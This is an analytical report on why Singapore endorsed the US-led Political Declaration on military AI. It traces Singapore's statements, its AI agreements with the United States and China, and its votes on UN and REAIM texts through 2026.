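Singapore mentioned the Declaration in some of its statements up to the first half of 2025. Three prominent statements from that autumn do not mention it.

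| Date | Statement | Mentions the Declaration? | Mentions REAIM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | MINDEF on the Seoul summit | No | Yes |
| October 2024 | Low, First Committee | Yes | Yes |
| February 2025 | Ng, roundtable on AI and defence | Yes | Yes |
| Probably spring 2025 | Government of Singapore, UN submission | Yes | Yes |
| 9 September 2025 | Zaqy Mohamad, Seoul Defense Dialogue | No | Yes |
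| 25 September 2025 | Balakrishnan, UN Security Council | No | Yes |
| 8 October 2025 | Lim, First Committee | No | Yes |

The two First Committee speeches make the best comparison because diplomats from the same mission were discussing successive versions of the same resolution. A year after Low spoke, Lim (2025), in *Statement by Brandon Lim, First Secretary at the General Debate*, likewise hoped that the UN discussions would complement other platforms, but named only REAIM as an example.

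Two weeks earlier, the foreign minister had told the Security Council about Singapore's national principles, its work in REAIM and two ASEAN initiatives on AI (Balakrishnan, 2025, *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*). He did not mention the Declaration, though it would have fitted easily into that list.

Singapore has not explained the change, and a handful of speeches is too few to show that it was policy. The speakers may have preferred to talk about work that Singapore had helped to organise. They may also have seen little point in citing a process with little recent activity. None of them criticised the Declaration, and Singapore does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement.

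## How does the endorsement fit Singapore's position between the United States and China?

Singapore endorsed a text that the United States had written and China did not support. Singapore is not a treaty ally of the United States, and it cooperates on AI with the United States in defence and with China in civilian technology. Since 2023 the American government has moved from recruiting support for the Declaration to opposing UN work on military AI, which Singapore still supports.

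### Defence AI with the United States

Singapore supports the AI Partnership for Defence, a US-led forum of defence organisations that are adopting AI. In 2024 Singapore and the United States also signed a memorandum on defence innovation and a statement of intent on data, analytics and AI. Ng described these agreements as part of an effort to build links with Singapore's "closest partners on military AI". The other partner he named was France, with which Singapore set up a joint research laboratory in 2023.

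The statement of intent dates from July 2024, when Ng was visiting Washington. Its purpose is quite different from the Declaration's. Ng said the two countries were working together "to accelerate and scale AI adoption in military applications", according to Breaking Defense's *US-Singapore boost artificial intelligence ties*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, thought Singapore's shipping data could be especially useful to the Americans because it could help train models to recognise normal traffic in the South China Sea and pick out anomalies. This was Clark's estimate of what Singapore could offer, not a published term of the agreement.

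### Civilian AI with China

Singapore signed an agreement with China on civilian AI and data on 27 June 2024, shortly before the American agreement. The two governments agreed to promote common baseline standards for moving data across borders and to exchange knowledge about data sharing. They also planned to develop rules and policies for AI, but few other details are public.

Ian Chong, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told Breaking Defense that Singapore would have to keep the two sets of commitments from interfering with each other. He said it needed "some sort of firewall in data sharing and systems", because either power might object to sharing data with the other, or to having its data pass through the same systems. Besides military data, Chong was concerned about supply-chain data and data on the logistics behind military activities, which could also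 be sensitive. There was no clear public answer on how Singapore would handle them.

This is difficult with shipping records, for example, because a freight company treats a record of vessel movements as commercial information, but the same record could train the surveillance models Clark described. If Singapore separated only the data it had labelled "military", it could miss such records. However, Chong was pointing to a risk and did not report that any data had leaked or that either power had complained.

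The Declaration doesn't help much with this problem because none of its ten measures deals with a government that shares data with two rival powers.

### Who supported which texts?

Singapore has supported every major text on military AI in the table below. The United States supported each one until 2025 but has supported none since.

| Text | Singapore | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
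| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| The Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Launched it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution 79/239 on military AI, 2024 | Co-sponsored | Co-sponsored and voted for | Neither opposed nor abstained in committee |
| UN resolution 80/58 on military AI, 2025 | Voted for in committee | Voted against | Voted for in committee |
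| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Voted for in committee | Voted against | Abstained in committee |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

In 2024, Singapore and the United States, but not China, were among the 22 original sponsors of a UN draft resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain, according to the text published through UNODA. The First Committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

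A year later the committee approved the follow-up by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), which records each state's vote and is more reliable than Klare's figure of 166. In December 2025 the full General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the states that opposed it or abstained, and neither Singapore nor China is among them. The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

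### Why did Washington turn against the UN resolution?

The US administration had changed between the two votes. In its explanation of vote, the United States said the Trump administration would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution could be a first step towards centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces, and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also said the United States was already the "gold standard" for military AI, having been the first to issue a policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt ethical principles.

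Resolution 80/58 provided for very little control. Its main practical result was three days of informal, non-binding talks in Geneva in June 2026. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about where such talks might lead, and that worry had some basis. Most of the states in Geneva wanted a new UN process on military AI, and many favoured an open-ended working group, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). But such a group would produce recommendations, which fall far short of controlling what American forces do.

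The United States did not attend the Geneva talks. Earlier in 2026, it had opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission. Because the commission works by consensus, the US objection meant that the commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

Washington has not rejected all UN work on security technology, though. In the statement explaining its vote on military AI, the United States also said it was pleased to join the consensus on the results of the UN's cybersecurity group, which Singapore had chaired. It dissociated itself from several paragraphs of the group's report, objecting in particular to references to gender and the UN's development goals. This is an encouraging precedent for Singapore, which would like a similar group on military AI, but a limited one, because the cybersecurity group had begun years earlier and the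 administration only had to decide whether to accept its results.

The American delegation also welcomed talks outside the UN, but Just Security reports that Washington has suspended its work on the Declaration. Horowitz and Kahn observe in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States sent a much smaller delegation to the 2026 summit of REAIM, which also meets outside the UN, than to the one in Seoul. The United States did not endorse the 2026 outcome, but it has not rejected REAIM as firmly as it has rejected a UN role, so it could still return.

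### What is in the Pathways to Action?

In February 2026, for the first time, neither the United States nor China endorsed the REAIM summit's document. In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, Harjani and Liu (2026) link the document's weaker support to worsening relations between China and the United States and between the United States and Europe. Eighty-five states attended the summit, nearly twice the number that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists as endorsers.

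The Pathways to Action is more specific than the Declaration in several places. It recommends legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, which the Declaration mentions only as an example of an appropriate step. It recommends that decision-support systems support human judgement without replacing it, a standard that would apply directly to software like the SAF's command system. REAIM also recommends that governments consider appointing a senior official for responsible AI, and that they share information, where national security permits, about how they conduct legal reviews.

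These recommendations are less demanding than they look. The endorsers "invite" governments, companies and others to follow them, whereas each of the Declaration's measures begins with "States should". The recommendation on legal reviews is also tied to each state's existing obligations and national procedures. Singapore is not bound by Article 36, so endorsing the document doesn't commit it to a new kind of review.

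Harjani and Liu note that the document omits three recommendations from REAIM's expert commission: a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. They think the first omission was predictable because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on their arsenals.

### What does China say it wants?

Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official, led China's delegation at the same summit. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, given in English in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li called for "human-centered" military AI and said that relevant weapon systems should always remain under human control. He said countries should stop seeking absolute military advantage, comply with international humanitarian law and support the UN in developing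 rules based on broad consensus. China would continue to bring AI into its own forces, he said, but would not engage in an arms race.

On human control this is stricter than the Declaration, which does not rule out autonomous weapons. China has been more cautious in its votes than in its language. In 2025 it abstained on a resolution in which the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and on another about lethal autonomous weapons.

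The ministry's account does not explain why China declined to endorse the Pathways to Action. According to Geopolitechs's summary, Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, explained the decision by arguing that principles such as "responsible use" were vague and that the document had no mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that had developed the technology early. Jin also wrote that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to develop it. Jin gave a similar reason for the American refusal, that Washington wanted to protect its lead.

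Singapore agrees with China about where governments should discuss military AI. In Geneva, China supported a new UN process, according to Just Security, and Singapore had already told the UN that it was open to a working group. But Singapore endorsed three texts from outside the UN (the Declaration, the Blueprint and the Pathways to Action), and China endorsed none of them.

### What happened in autumn 2026?

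On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI, again led by South Korea and the Netherlands, with 171 states in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use (Nguyen 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). Nguyen does not report how individual states voted, but Singapore very probably supported the resolution because it was in the core group behind the first two.

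Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also moved forward in November. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the 128 participating states agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future measures would be binding.

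The drafting matters to Singapore, which is a party to the convention, along with China and the United States. The parties decide by consensus, so all three countries can take part without the risk of being outvoted.

REAIM will also continue. Kenya announced in Geneva that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, which settles the doubt Harjani and Liu expressed in February.

### Was the endorsement a way of siding with Washington?

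Singapore does not appear to have published a specific reason for endorsing the Declaration. Its ministers and diplomats have spoken more generally about the need for early rules on military AI and about forums that complement each other. Its motives therefore have to be inferred from what it has done.

The timing is the best evidence that Singapore wanted to align itself with the United States. It joined early, without any of its Southeast Asian neighbours, when the Declaration was still an American project with few supporters. Within about a year it had also signed two defence technology documents with Washington. Jin makes a version of this argument about American policy in general, claiming that Washington prefers "small-circle" rules among its allies to rules it would have to negotiate with China. Jin does not mention Singapore or the Declaration, but on this view Singapore joined the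 circle without being an ally.

In his February 2025 speech, Ng grouped the endorsement with Singapore's own principles and REAIM, not with the bilateral agreements. The event was about "allied" AI and had an American co-host, so he could easily have presented the endorsement as a sign of closeness to Washington.

Singapore's vote for resolution 80/58 adds only weak evidence against alignment with the United States, because Australia, Japan, South Korea and Britain, all American allies, also voted for it. The vote on AI in nuclear command is a better test because those allies split. Japan and South Korea abstained, Britain voted against and Australia voted in favour. Singapore also voted in favour, as did every other member of ASEAN, according to the United Nations. Singapore belongs to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, so it had reasons to support that resolution regardless of the US position.

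These votes show that Singapore's support for rules on military AI no longer depends on American support, if it ever did. They don't rule out that Singapore sided with Washington in 2023, two years earlier and under a different American administration.

### Does Singapore support rules wherever governments make them?

As a small state, Singapore has an interest in rules that larger states also follow, and its support for American, REAIM, UN and ASEAN texts fits that interest well. When Singapore endorsed the Pathways to Action, neither the United States nor China had done so. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that countries find it hard to sign statements of principle that the great powers might oppose, so endorsing the Pathways took slightly more independence than Singapore's earlier endorsements.

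They also argue that middle powers can either lead work on military AI or wait until Washington's approach becomes clearer. They name Singapore as a co-host of the 2024 summit and recommend that REAIM take over some of the Declaration's work on helping states build expertise. If that happened, Singapore could continue this work without the United States calling another meeting.

One problem with this explanation is that none of the texts in the table creates new legal duties for Singapore, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Singapore's record shows support for rules that leave much to its own judgement, which is a weaker commitment than support for rules in general.

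These texts also cannot show whether Singapore would be equally ready to support a Chinese one, because China led none of them. The United States wrote the Political Declaration. The Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies, led REAIM and the resolutions on military AI, and Mexico led the resolution on nuclear command.

### Was it a low-cost hedge?

Hedging means keeping good relations with rival powers so as not to depend too much on either. The Declaration required little of Singapore, since it was not binding and partly resembled Singapore's own principles. The endorsement also did not prevent cooperation with China, which signed the agreement on civilian AI and data with Singapore less than eight months later.

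But an endorsement isn't a hedge just because it was easy to give. A government that mainly wanted to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing could have endorsed only the REAIM Call to Action, which both had supported. Singapore instead endorsed the Declaration, the one early text that the United States supported and China did not.

Hedging describes Singapore's two 2024 agreements better than it describes the endorsement. The agreements gave Singapore access to both countries' expertise and kept defence work separate from civilian work, at least formally. Hedging also doesn't explain why Singapore would put diplomatic effort into hosting consultations and preparing UN resolutions, when endorsing a few documents would have been enough to stay on good terms with everyone.

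Singapore's support for flexible, non-binding rules explains more of its record than either of the other motives, though its closeness to Washington helps explain why it endorsed the Declaration so early. The talks on autonomous weapons could be a harder test over the next two years. If many states push for a binding agreement and the United States resists, Singapore will have to decide whether it wants rules that would limit its own forces as well as other countries'.
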